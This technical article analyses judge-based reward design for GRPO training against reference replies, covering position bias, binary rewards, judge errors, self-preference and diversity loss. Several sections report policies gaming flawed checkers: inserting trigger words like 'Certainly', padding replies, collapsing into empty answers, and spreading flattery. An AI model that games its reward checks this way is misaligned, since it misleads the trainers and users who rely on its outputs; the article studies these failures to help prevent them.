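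Counting ties as wins rather than losses can change training a great deal. Suppose a policy's rollouts beat R 45% of the time, tie 40% and lose 15%. Then *p* is 0.45 if ties count as losses and 0.85 if they count as wins. With eight rollouts per prompt, all eight would get the same reward in about 1% of groups under the first rule and 27% under the second. The policy learns nothing from those groups.

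Judges also favour replies for their position. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good replies 60% of the time, which is about the rate Jia and colleagues found for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the Bradley-Terry formula, this is equivalent to raising the first reply's score by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the rollout always comes first, every rollout gets the same advantage, as if the reference were 0.41 points weaker. If the order varies at random within a group, some rollouts gain 0.41 points and others lose as much, so the update partly reinforces rollouts that happened to be placed first.

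The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, with the order swapped, and to require a win both times. This lowers the number of undeserved wins but also the number of deserved ones. Let *T* be the probability that the judge awards a win to a rollout that really is better than the reference, and *F* the probability that it awards one to a rollout that is not. The useful signal is *T* − *F*, for reasons given below. If the two verdicts are independent and equally accurate, requiring both changes the signal to

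$$T^2 - F^2 = (T-F)(T+F)$$

The second verdict therefore helps only if *T* + *F* is greater than 1. For a lenient judge with *T* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.3, the signal rises from 0.60 to 0.72. For a strict judge with *T* = 0.6 and *F* = 0.1, it falls from 0.50 to 0.35.

Real verdicts are not independent, so extra votes help less than they do in such calculations. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, cites a finding that nine leading judge models together provide only about as much independent information as two votes. Repeating the question with the answers in the same order also leaves the position bias in place.

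Trainers can reduce the bias in the judge itself. To prepare their judge, Jia and colleagues showed Claude 1,000 labelled pairs in both orders and kept the 500 on which it agreed with the label both times. When they trained the judge with reinforcement learning, they also gave less weight to correct verdicts for whichever position it was favouring. If 60 of 100 verdicts in a batch go to the first text, a correct verdict for a first text gets a weight of 0.8 and one for a second text gets 1.2. Zhang and colleagues tested whether their smaller judge gave consistent verdicts when the texts swapped positions, and then used its reasoning to train the larger one.

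### Where the reference cancels

A simple way to use a reference with a scalar reward model is to subtract its score from the rollout's. In GRPO this has no effect. If $s_i$ is the score of rollout *i* and $s_z$ the score of the reference, the subtraction lowers every reward in the group by $s_z$. The mean falls by $s_z$ too, and the standard deviation stays the same:

$$\frac{(s_i - s_z) - (\mathrm{mean}(s) - s_z)}{\mathrm{std}(s)} = \frac{s_i - \mathrm{mean}(s)}{\mathrm{std}(s)}$$

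Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number changes nothing either, so GRPO behaves the same whether a loss earns 0 or −1. One of the corrections that Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) use for a checker's errors, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, shifts and rescales the binary reward. Group normalisation would have erased this correction, so they applied it in place of the normalised advantage.

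A fixed reference can still affect the advantages if the trainer passes the difference in scores through a curve or cuts it off at a threshold. It can also affect them if the judge reads both replies, because the judge's score for the rollout may then depend on what R contains.

Suppose a scalar reward model gives four rollouts scores of 1, 2, 3 and 7. The last is a padded reply like B, which the model overrates because it is long. The reference scores 2.5. The table shows the advantages computed from the raw scores, from the sigmoid of each score's margin over the reference, and from wins and losses against the reference.

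| Rollout's score | Raw score | Sigmoid of the difference | Win or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.99 | −1.20 | −1 |
| 2 | −0.55 | −0.55 | −1 |
| 3 | −0.11 | +0.26 | +1 |
| 7 (padded) | +1.65 | +1.48 | +1 |

With raw scores, the update reinforces only the padded reply and makes the decent reply with a score of 3 slightly less likely. With wins and losses, it reinforces both equally. If more padding raised the padded reply's score to 70, the win-or-loss column would not change, but the raw-score advantages of the other three replies would all fall between −0.61 and −0.54, so the policy would learn almost nothing about which of them was better.

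These benefits depend on the reference's score. If the reference scored 5 instead of 2.5, only the padded reply would win. Its advantage would be +1.73, and the other three replies would each get −0.58. Training would then reinforce the padded reply more strongly than it does with raw scores.

A threshold also does not stop the reward model from ranking the padded reply first. A judge that compares both replies and does not reward the padding would make the third rollout the only winner and give it the +1.73. In this example, replacing the judge matters more than changing the shape of the reward.

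### How much a group can teach

For a binary reward, the advantages depend only on the share of rollouts that win. Substituting *p* for the mean and √(*p*(1 − *p*)) for the standard deviation gives

$$\hat{A}_{\text{win}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{loss}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) and *SPPO* (2026) both derive this result. When half the rollouts win, the advantages are +1 and −1. When only one of eight wins, it gets +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38. Rare wins therefore have a strong effect early in training, as do rare losses once the policy usually wins. This is useful if the judge is right, but if the single win was a mistake, the update reinforces that rollout more strongly than it would a correctly judged win in a balanced group.

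A group has no effect when all its rollouts win or all lose. If the *G* rollouts are independent, the chance that all win is $p^G$ and the chance that all lose is $(1-p)^G$, so

$$P(\text{no signal}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

| Win probability | *G* = 8 | *G* = 16 | *G* = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.80 | 16.8% | 2.8% | under 0.01% |
| 0.90 | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
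| 0.95 | 66.3% | 44.0% | 3.8% |
| 0.99 | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |

The figures for *p* = 0.05 are the same as for *p* = 0.95. With a fixed reference, *p* rises as the policy improves, so training loses signal on the prompts where it has worked. A trainer can filter out the uniform groups and draw new ones, but at *p* = 0.95 and *G* = 8 it must draw about three groups to get one useful group.

The average win rate can hide the problem. If half the prompts have a win probability of 0.95 and the other half 0.05, the average is 50%, but two thirds of groups of eight still produce no update.

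*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the speed of learning in an idealised version of GRPO with very large groups and small steps. With a perfect judge, the win probability *p* changes at a rate proportional to $[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$. This rate is highest at *p* = 0.5 and falls to about 8% of that maximum at *p* = 0.95. Because the model already assumes very large groups, larger groups alone would not restore the original speed. A policy that never wins at the start cannot learn to win in this model, because there are no wins to reinforce.

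### The best policy under a KL penalty

The formulas so far describe single updates. To find where a long run would end up, consider the objective from the start of this article, the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model π₀. The policy that maximises it is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Wang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?*, state this result for binary rewards. One way to see it is to write out the objective. It equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and π\*, and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two are the same.

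For a binary reward, the exponential is $e^{1/\beta}$ for every winning reply and 1 for every losing reply. Training therefore multiplies the probability of every winning reply by the same factor, no matter how clearly it wins. If the starting model writes winning reply A three times as often as winning reply B, the optimal policy does too.

The odds of winning grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. With β = 1, a policy that started with a 25% chance of winning ends at 48%. With the β = 0.04 used in DeepSeekMath, the factor is about 72 billion, so the optimal policy nearly always wins. This small penalty does little to stop the policy from learning to win, but it still determines the relative probabilities of the winning replies.

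Suppose the starting model writes the decent reply, which scores 3, three times as often as the padded reply, which scores 7. The next table shows which reply the optimal policy would write more often.

| Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | padded, 18 times as often | padded, about 10⁴³ times as often |
| Sigmoid of the difference | decent, 2.1 times as often | padded, about 3,200 times as often |
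| Win or loss | decent, 3 times as often | decent, 3 times as often |

The sigmoid shrinks the padded reply's lead to 0.37. This may have little effect in a single update, but even a small difference in reward eventually dominates when the penalty is weak. Only the binary reward preserves the starting model's preference between the two replies.

This requires a judge that always gives the same verdict on the same pair. If the verdicts vary, the expected reward for a reply is its probability of winning, which is higher for a clear winner than for a narrow one. If they follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the expected reward equals the sigmoid of the score difference, so the binary reward has the same optimum as the sigmoid and padding again raises the expected reward. A generative judge that samples its reasoning is likely to fall between a fully consistent judge and a Bradley-Terry one.

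GRPO also differs from the simple objective in dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. In Mroueh's analysis, which leaves out clipping, this changes the exponent from 1/β to $1/(\beta\sqrt{p(1-p)})$. Since the square root is never more than 0.5, the change at least halves the effective KL coefficient. All winning replies are still scaled by the same factor, and Mroueh proves that the process settles at a higher win probability than the starting model's. Gupta and Joshi point out that the proof covers any binary reward, so GRPO also amplifies replies that win by mistake.

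Without a KL penalty, the proportions among winning replies change during training. Rad and colleagues group similar answers into types and find that a type gains share among the winners only if its share exceeds the sum of all the squared shares. Suppose the policy has three good ways to answer the grieving user. In half of its winning replies it asks about the dog, in 30% it responds to the sister's remark, and in 20% it offers to talk about something else. The squares add up to 0.38, so only the question about the dog gains share, and it eventually replaces the other two. The judge counts all three as winners, so the loss of variety comes entirely from the algorithm. This result is also a derivation that assumes very large groups, and small groups add random drift.

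### Random mistakes by the judge

A judge that sometimes errs still produces zeros and ones. With $r^*$ for the correct verdict and $\tilde{r}$ for the actual one, and with *T* and *F* as before,

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{r} \mid r^*] = F + (T-F)\,r^*$$

A rollout that should lose has an expected reward of *F*, and one that should win has an expected reward of *T*. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which cancels the constant *F* and leaves the difference *T* − *F*, known as Youden's index, or *J*. A perfect judge has a *J* of 1, and one that guesses at random has a *J* of 0.

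Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the effect. Rad and colleagues show that the gap in expected advantage between deserving and undeserving rollouts is *J* divided by the standard deviation of the observed rewards. For a judge with *T* = 0.85 and *F* = 0.30, *J* is 0.55. When half the rollouts deserve to win, the gap is 56% of what a perfect judge would give. When 90% deserve to win, it falls to 41%, because the judge's errors add variation to groups that would otherwise be nearly uniform.

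Echo-N1's 32B judge was between 69.0% and 84.5% accurate in single comparisons of unfamiliar replies, so its *J* is between 0.38 and 0.69 if the judge errs equally often in both directions. The pairs in training may be harder, because there the judge has to distinguish a rollout from a reference of similar quality.

Rad and colleagues predict that the policy improves if *J* is positive, drifts if it is zero and gets worse if it is negative. As long as *J* is positive, noise slows learning but does not change the final result, and halving *J* roughly doubles the training needed. In the same model, false rejections mainly slow the last stage of training. Cutting the failure rate a hundredfold takes about 10 times as long if the judge never rejects a deserving rollout, and about 100 times as long if it sometimes does.

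They tested the prediction by training a three-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial errors in the reward. Accuracy rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative. Within the limited budget of a training run, the type of error also mattered. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, accuracy was 20.8 with correct rewards. With a *J* of 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false wins.

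Other experiments found that models can tolerate many random errors, though the limit varies. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on programming tasks. The model stayed within one percentage point of its noise-free result with up to 20% noise, and within about two points at 30%, though the confidence intervals include larger losses. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which a Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test with 40% of the rewards flipped, compared with 75.9% without errors. In the same experiments, a Llama model collapsed at 30%, although *J* was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning at that level.

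*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a similar split. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong labels. Llama models deteriorated at 50%, and so did Qwen models on graph problems. A trainer therefore cannot use tests on one model to set a safe error rate for another.

### Mistakes a policy can learn to cause

Random errors affect all rollouts alike, but a judge's real errors usually depend on what the reply says, so a policy can learn to write replies that trigger them.

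Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built such errors into a checker for arithmetic problems, so they always knew the right verdict. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the policy stopped using the format and learned almost as well as with a correct checker. Accepting wrong answers did more harm. When the checker accepted any reply containing the word "Certainly", the policy learned to include it, and true accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% when the checker was correct. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the policy began writing code-like text followed by an arbitrary number.

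The overall error rate at the start did not predict these outcomes. Gupta and Joshi explain that the damage depends on the advantage a reply gains from containing the trigger, multiplied by how often the policy initially produces the trigger. A trigger that worked only half the time gave too little advantage for the policy to exploit it.

The same arithmetic suggests how flattery could spread. Suppose 5% of the policy's replies flatter the user, as reply C does, and beat the reference 90% of the time, while other replies beat it 50% of the time. The overall win probability is 52%, compared with 50% without the flattery, so the flaw would barely change an average over the judge's verdicts. But a flattering reply has an average advantage of about +0.76, and about a third of all groups of eight contain at least one. These numbers are invented, but they show why a trainer has to test a judge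 for particular weaknesses as well as for average accuracy.

Structured errors can harm training even when they are not extreme. In one experiment by Cai and colleagues, the checker accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on the format. *J* was positive for both formats, yet training lowered average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 20.3% to 17.6%. When they corrected the updates for the error rates, accuracy rose above 31%. When they instead used a language-model judge directly as the reward, all four models did worse than with a rule-based checker, and a small Llama model fell from 12.6% before training to 8.7% after it.

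Their more stable correction needs only an estimate of how often the checker rejects correct answers. For mathematics, they got this estimate by having a second model recheck a sample of the rejections. A second judge could do the same for empathetic dialogue, but nobody could confirm that its verdicts were better than the first judge's.

Persistent errors do not always lead to exploitation. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks, once with the original tests, which accept some wrong programs, and once with far more tests per task. The weak tests inflated the measured reward by 8.37 points, but the two trained models' accuracy on other tasks differed by only 0.20 points. Undeserved wins did not become more common during training, and the untrained model already wrote the same wrong programs. Zhang limits the conclusion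 to small models and runs of 400 steps. The loopholes were specific to single tasks, whereas flattery works with almost any prompt.

### Are binary rewards harder to exploit?

Cai and colleagues write that many systems use binary rewards in order to reduce exploitation. For a reward against a reference, the case for this rests on four premises:

1. Many of a judge's weaknesses are a matter of degree, so that the more of some feature a reply contains, the higher its score.
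2. A binary reward stops rising once the reply wins, so adding more of the feature earns nothing.
3. Good replies can win as well, so the policy can earn the full reward without using the feature.
4. Among winning replies, the KL penalty favours those the starting model already tended to write, and few of these rely on the feature.

The first premise is well supported for length, which grew steadily in the experiments of Singhal and colleagues and in the WorldPM runs. The second follows from the formula if the judge's verdicts are consistent, and weakens as they become more variable. The third depends on the reference, as the example with a reference score of 5 shows. The fourth holds for the mathematical optimum, but a real run may stop far from it. Also, if the starting model already flatters people, the penalty for moving away from it won't prevent flattery.

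If all four premises hold, a policy gains little by continuing to exaggerate a feature. Reward hacking came later when Zhang and colleagues switched WorldPM to a binary reward, which fits this argument but does not show which premise was responsible.

The argument does not cover tricks that work immediately. If one flattering sentence is enough to beat the reference, it earns the same full reward as the best possible reply. Gupta and Joshi describe a binary judge that approved empty answers to mathematics problems. In 5 of 10 training runs, the policy learned to exploit such a weakness and collapsed, mostly into empty answers, within about 170 steps. With another judge, 94% of the policy's outputs eventually consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Echo-N1's first human-likeness reward was also binary, and the policy learned to exploit it with strange text. Mroueh notes that earlier work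 also found reward hacking with binary checks of formatting rules when the KL penalty was weak.

A second objection is that binary rewards discard useful information. If all four rollouts lose to R, they all score zero, and the policy cannot learn which were less bad, as it could from scores of 1 and 2. This matters most early in training, when a weak policy seldom wins. With a continuous reward, the policy can learn from such groups, but only if the judge's margins reflect quality, and they often did not where length was involved.

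A binary reward also turns a tiny difference into a full win or loss. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reply that scores 0.1 above the reference wins only 52.5% of the time, yet the verdict changes the policy as much as a decisive one would. Such near-ties become common when the policy's replies reach the level of the reference. Judges may also become less reliable as replies improve. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of wrong answers one judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger. That judge worked without a reference, and whether one would slow the decline is an open question.

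## Risks of training against a single reference

A win-against-reference reward compares every rollout for a prompt with the same reply. If that reply is too easy to beat, has an unusual flaw or suits only some users, the problem affects every reward for the prompt. Researchers have measured few of these effects during training. Most of the evidence comes from evaluation, where a judge compares finished models.

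### References that are too weak or too strong

A policy soon beats a weak reference with nearly every rollout, and it may never beat an excellent one. In both cases the rollouts in a group earn equal rewards, so the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

Benchmarks have a similar problem. Comparing every pair of models takes many judgments, so Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare all models with a single one, the anchor. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of anchor matters. They tried 22 models as the anchor on Arena-Hard's 750 prompts, which include 500 difficult questions on subjects like software and mathematics and 250 creative writing requests. Five open models served as judges. Each judge also compared every pair of the 22 models on every prompt, which came to 866,250 comparisons across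 the five judges. The researchers then checked the rankings from single anchors against the ranking from all pairs.

The table shows five of the anchors, with DeepSeek-V3 as judge. Kendall's correlation is the share of model pairs ordered the same way in two rankings minus the share ordered in opposite ways. The human ranking comes from votes on Chatbot Arena. A comparison between two models on a prompt counts as informative if their verdicts against the anchor differ.

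| Anchor | Correlation with all-pairs ranking | Correlation with human ranking | Informative comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.957 | 0.514 | 57.8% |
| o3 Mini | 0.948 | 0.486 | 61.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.905 | 0.581 | 59.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.827 | 0.448 | 50.9% |
| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 | 45.5% |

Middling models made the best anchors. The ranking based on Gemma had a correlation of 0.957, which means it put 5 of the 231 model pairs in the wrong order. The ranking based on o3, the strongest of the 22 models, put 21 in the wrong order. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so the judge could at most distinguish a slight loss from a clear one, and a binary reward would discard even that difference.

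o3 was the worst anchor with all five judges, whether the standard was the all-pairs ranking or the human one. The evidence against weak anchors is less uniform. With two of the judges, Llama 4 Maverick gave a better ranking than the average anchor, though these judges may not have placed it near the bottom. A smaller test with 11 models on AlpacaEval's prompts supports the general pattern. There the old and weak Falcon 40B was the worst anchor, at 0.600, and Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B were the best, at 0.964.

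The choice of anchor mattered at least as much as the choice of judge. For a given judge, the correlation with the human ranking differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between a good anchor and a bad one. The correlation differed by 0.18 between the best and worst judges when each used all pairs.

Applying these results to training is a plausible inference, because a win-or-loss reward also provides the most training signal when half the rollouts win. A reference at about the policy's own level therefore best distinguishes between its rollouts, just as an anchor of middling strength best distinguishes between models.

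A strong reference should be less of a problem in training than a strong anchor is in a benchmark. The benchmark has one reply from each model per prompt, whereas GRPO samples a group of replies and gets a training signal even if only one of them beats the reference.

Weak references are harder to avoid, because the reference stays fixed while the policy improves. Don-Yehiya and colleagues point out that an anchor is middling only relative to the models being compared, so stronger models are best compared against a stronger one. By the same logic, a reference that suits the policy at the start of training will be too weak later. Zhang and colleagues gave Echo-N1 modestly graded references and dropped prompts on which the policy already won easily, but they did both before training began. Reward rose steadily during that training, which suggests that the policy had not yet outgrown most of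 its references, although part of the reward was for sounding human.

### Exploiting the reference's weak points

R, the reference reply to the user whose dog died, contains nothing specific to this dog and no questions. The easiest way to beat R is to add what it lacks, and the policy may learn to do that without keeping what R does well.

Suppose a judge's overall impression is the sum of two scores out of 5, one for warmth and one for attention to the user's own situation. R gets 4 for warmth and 1 for attention. A rollout that asks for the dog's name, breed and age but barely mentions the user's grief might get 2 for warmth and 5 for attention. It would beat R by 7 to 5 despite being much colder. A rollout with 5 for warmth and 2 for attention would earn the same reward, but a rollout can gain only one point over R on warmth and up to four on attention, so most ways to beat R involve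 attention.

Training against a single reference distorts the policy more when the references share flaws. If nearly all of them fail to ask a question, for example, the policy can learn to end every reply with one. If some are vague and others are too long, no single correction beats them all, so the policy has to improve more generally. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the references for Echo-N1, and they all had the same grade. They probably shared some habits, although their flaws may have varied, since that grade covers problems with wording, timing and depth.

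No published experiment appears to have measured this effect. Echo-N1's results are consistent with it, because the model became good at helping simulated users see their problems differently but stayed weak at emotional acceptance. If its references were already warm but shallow, the model could have beaten them more easily by offering insight than by being warmer. Testing this explanation would require grading the references separately on each kind of empathy.

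The reward is meant to encourage the policy to correct the reference's flaws. Doing so is harmful only if the judge overlooks what the rollout loses by making the correction, or if the policy applies the correction where it doesn't fit. For example, a closing question helps a user who wants to talk, but it is tiresome for a user who has just said that she doesn't.

### Beating R without beating what R beats

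A trainer who rewards replies for beating a reference reply, R, assumes that those replies are better than ones that lose to R. This requires the judge's preferences to be transitive, meaning that a judge who prefers A to R and R to B also prefers A to B.

Judges' preferences are often not transitive. A judge might prefer reply A to the reference R because A asks about the dog, R to reply B because R acknowledges the grief, and B to A because B offers practical help. The judge's reasons change from pair to pair. A would then get a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, so training would make A more likely and B less likely, even though the same judge prefers B to A. With one reference, the trainer would never find out, because the judge never compares two rollouts.

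*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on AlpacaEval's prompts. For each of four sets of three models, a judge compared every pair in both orders. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, the preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% to 8.5% of prompts. The rate was highest when all three models were about equally good. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was between 20.9% and 22.9% in every set.

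Much of this came from position bias. For over 96% of the prompts, GPT-3.5-Turbo changed its preference in at least one comparison when the replies swapped places. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced cycles on prompts where its preferences were the same in both orders, so position bias was not the only cause. Asking the judge to reason in writing first reduced position bias but made cycles more common. Allowing ties increased both. A structured checklist slightly reduced the number of cycles. The result for written reasoning may be a concern for generative judges like Echo-N1's, although Xu and colleagues tested prompted judges from 2023, not judges trained to reason about empathy.

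Cycles are most common among replies of similar quality. In training, the rollouts in a group all come from one policy, and a well-chosen reference is about as good as they are, so cycles should be more common than in a benchmark that includes both strong and weak models.

Cycles on single prompts may largely cancel over a whole dataset. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all prompts, they found no cycles among 20 models, only small inconsistencies. As a contestant, GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. Even such small inconsistencies affected the rankings. When each of the 20 models served in turn as the fixed opponent, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout.

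Training also averages over many prompts, so cycles without a pattern would add noise rather than push the policy in a wrong direction. But the cycles could have a pattern if the judge's verdicts depend on one quality when it compares rollouts with the reference and on another when it compares them with each other. Echo-N1's win rates in the private empathy test were much less consistent than those in Xu and colleagues' example, which suggests that verdicts on empathetic replies may fit a single scale less well than verdicts on replies to general instructions.

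### Judges that prefer familiar text

If the judge, the reference and the policy have related origins, a reply may win because its style is familiar to the judge. In Echo-N1, Gemini wrote the references and both replies in the pairs that trained the judge. The judge and the policy also both started from Qwen3-32B. The judge could therefore favour Gemini's style, Qwen's style or both.

Such favouritism is difficult to measure because a judge may prefer its own family's replies simply because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) therefore kept the replies fixed and changed the judge. A judge from each of four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compared all the pairs, in both orders, on 194 prompts. No judge assessed its own replies. Replies received 6.7 percentage points more support from their own family's judge than from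 the other judges, with differences ranging from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. The difference did not shrink when the researchers adjusted for human verdicts on the same pairs, though the two human raters agreed on only two thirds of the items.

Simply comparing a judge's support for its own model family with its support for other families would have been badly misleading. It gives a bias of 16 points for Qwen and roughly zero for Yi, mainly because Qwen's replies were the best and Yi's were the worst.

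Other studies disagree about which judges show this bias. *Play Favorites* (2025), which also controls for quality, finds that GPT and Claude judges favour their own families but Llama and Mistral judges do not. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the effect is +3.8 points for Gemma, +2.6 for Llama and −2.8 for Qwen. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) finds no significant preference for any of three families after similar controls. A judge's preference for its own replies, as opposed to its family's, varies even more, from −38% to +90% across judges on Arena-Hard in *UDA* (2025). A trainer therefore cannot rely on a standard correction and would have to measure the bias of the particular judge.

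*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the judges with a relatively strong preference for their own answers, although it studied multimodal judges. This preference may have affected the simulated conversations that tested Echo-N1, since Gemini tracked the users' needs and also scored highest.

A uniform bias would do little damage in training. If the judge adds the same bonus to every rollout's score because the policy and judge belong to the same model family, this has the same effect as using a slightly weaker reference. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a rise in win probability from 50% to 56.7% corresponds to a bonus of only about 0.27 points. Position mattered far more than family in Awuni and colleagues' data. The judges chose the first reply 77.8% of the time, and 55.4% of their verdicts changed when the replies swapped places.

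A bias that differs between rollouts is more serious, and family preference probably comes from a bias of this kind. Awuni and colleagues measured the probability each judge assigned to each reply. On average, a token in a reply from the judge's own family was about twice as probable as one in another family's reply. Controlling for this measure shrank the family effect by 61%. They do not claim that predictability causes the preference, but if it does, the rollouts most predictable to the judge will get higher rewards. The grieving user could then receive stock phrases of sympathy rather than an unusual remark that fits her. The KL penalty would not prevent this, because it also pushes training toward text that is probable under the starting model.

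A model's preferences can also pass to another model through training data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned small models on 30,000 replies written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models judge the results. Its leakage score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under both teachers, as a percentage of that average. If a student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other student's teacher judges, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

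| Pair of teachers | Mistral 7B as student | Qwen 2.5 14B as student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect was large in both pairs that included Gemini and almost absent in the third. It grew with the share of the teacher's data in the training set and was stronger on subjective questions, which is a reason to expect it in empathetic dialogue. But these students were trained by imitation, and a policy trained to beat Gemini's replies may acquire less of Gemini's style because it does not copy them. It could still learn whatever distinguishes Gemini's better replies from its worse ones, because the judge was trained on pairs in which Gemini wrote both.

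Li and colleagues measured judges' bias in a final evaluation, but nobody appears to have compared two reinforcement learning runs that differ only in whether the judge and the reference have related origins.

### One reference for different users

Suppose two people send the same message about the dog and the sister. One has been writing long, open messages all week. The other answers in a few words and changes the subject when a reply mentions her feelings. R suits the second user because it acknowledges the loss and asks nothing of her, while she might find the question about the dog in reply A intrusive. The first user may find R impersonal and prefer A.

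A judge that reads only the last message must give the same verdict in both cases. If 70% of users would prefer A to R and the judge consistently picks A, A earns the full reward every time. The reward then does not train the policy to write anything else for the other 30%.

Counting only strict wins also creates a problem for the reserved user. A rollout that shows the same restraint as R is roughly a tie, so it earns nothing. The policy must do something R does not to earn a reward, even when the user needs nothing more. This is less of a problem in Echo-N1, because its references have a low grade, and a reply with a grade of 3 has some flaw to correct. But the grade is an estimate of what the user would want, and it can be wrong.

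Zhang and colleagues address the problem of a single standard by inferring the user's needs from the conversation, both when Gemini writes the reference and when the judge compares it with a rollout. R is therefore a standard only for that conversation. If the prompt includes the reserved user's earlier messages, the judge can recognise that A's question is unwelcome, and the policy can learn from them when to ask.

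This improves on a single standard, but it only works if the conversation contains the necessary evidence. Someone who opens with the message about her dog has given the judge almost none. The judge will still produce a profile, probably based on what most people want, which brings back the majority's standard in a less visible form.

The judge's test results also don't show that it infers needs correctly. The better reply in each training pair was one that Gemini rated best for the user it had inferred, and a human annotator checked the inference. Accuracy on such pairs measures agreement with Gemini and the annotator. Zhang and colleagues object that human raters drift towards their own preferences, and this objection applies to the annotator's check too. It would apply less if the annotator had also played the user in the conversation, as annotators did in some of the fine-tuning data,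 because they would know what they had wanted to hear.

Tests after training give some evidence that the policy learned to adapt. The simulated users included receptive ones, who open up readily, and defensive ones, who resist help. The untrained Qwen3-32B hardly ever connected with the defensive users, while Echo-N1 did well with both types. But Zhang and colleagues did not train a second policy with a judge that ignores the user's profile, so the improvement could come from better replies in general. A more direct test would keep the message and both replies fixed, replace an expressive user's earlier conversation with a reserved user's, and check whether the judge changes its choice.

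### Loss of variety

Training with references can make a model's replies more alike in two ways. If the model imitates the references, it picks up the habits of whoever wrote them. If it is rewarded for beating them, it may find one style that usually wins and use it with every user.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much variety a model loses at each stage of training. They used the seven-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, whose developers released copies after every stage. They had each copy write 16 replies to every prompt in 15 tasks, and measured variety as the average difference in meaning among the 16. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the variety of the base model, which had not yet gone through any of these stages.

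| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (imitates the reasoning of two models) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (imitates a wider range of sources) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Imitation removed the most variety, especially when the examples came from only two models. DPO removed a further 23 points from the Instruct version, while reinforcement learning had little effect on average. This is only weak evidence that rewarding a model for beating the reference preserves more variety than imitating it, because reinforcement learning in the Think and Instruct versions used verifiable rewards, which put little pressure on the style of open-ended replies. On school mathematics problems, where the reward did favour one approach, the Instruct version lost 37% of the base model's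 variety during reinforcement learning.

Story writing is closer to empathetic dialogue, and there the models gained quality but lost variety. The base model's 16 stories amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones by the researchers' measure. The Think and Instruct versions produced only about 2.6, yet a language model preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept all the variety but won only about half their comparisons, because their training had not rewarded good stories.

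Varied wording can hide this loss. As the Think version's stories became more alike in meaning, a measure of vocabulary variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80. If a policy always asked the grieving user about her dog but phrased the question in a hundred different ways, a trainer who counted repeated phrases would not notice that the responses had the same content.

The instruction-tuned models in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) also wrote less varied stories than their base models, measured by features like location, genre and the main character's name. The larger tuned models generally had less variety than the smaller ones.

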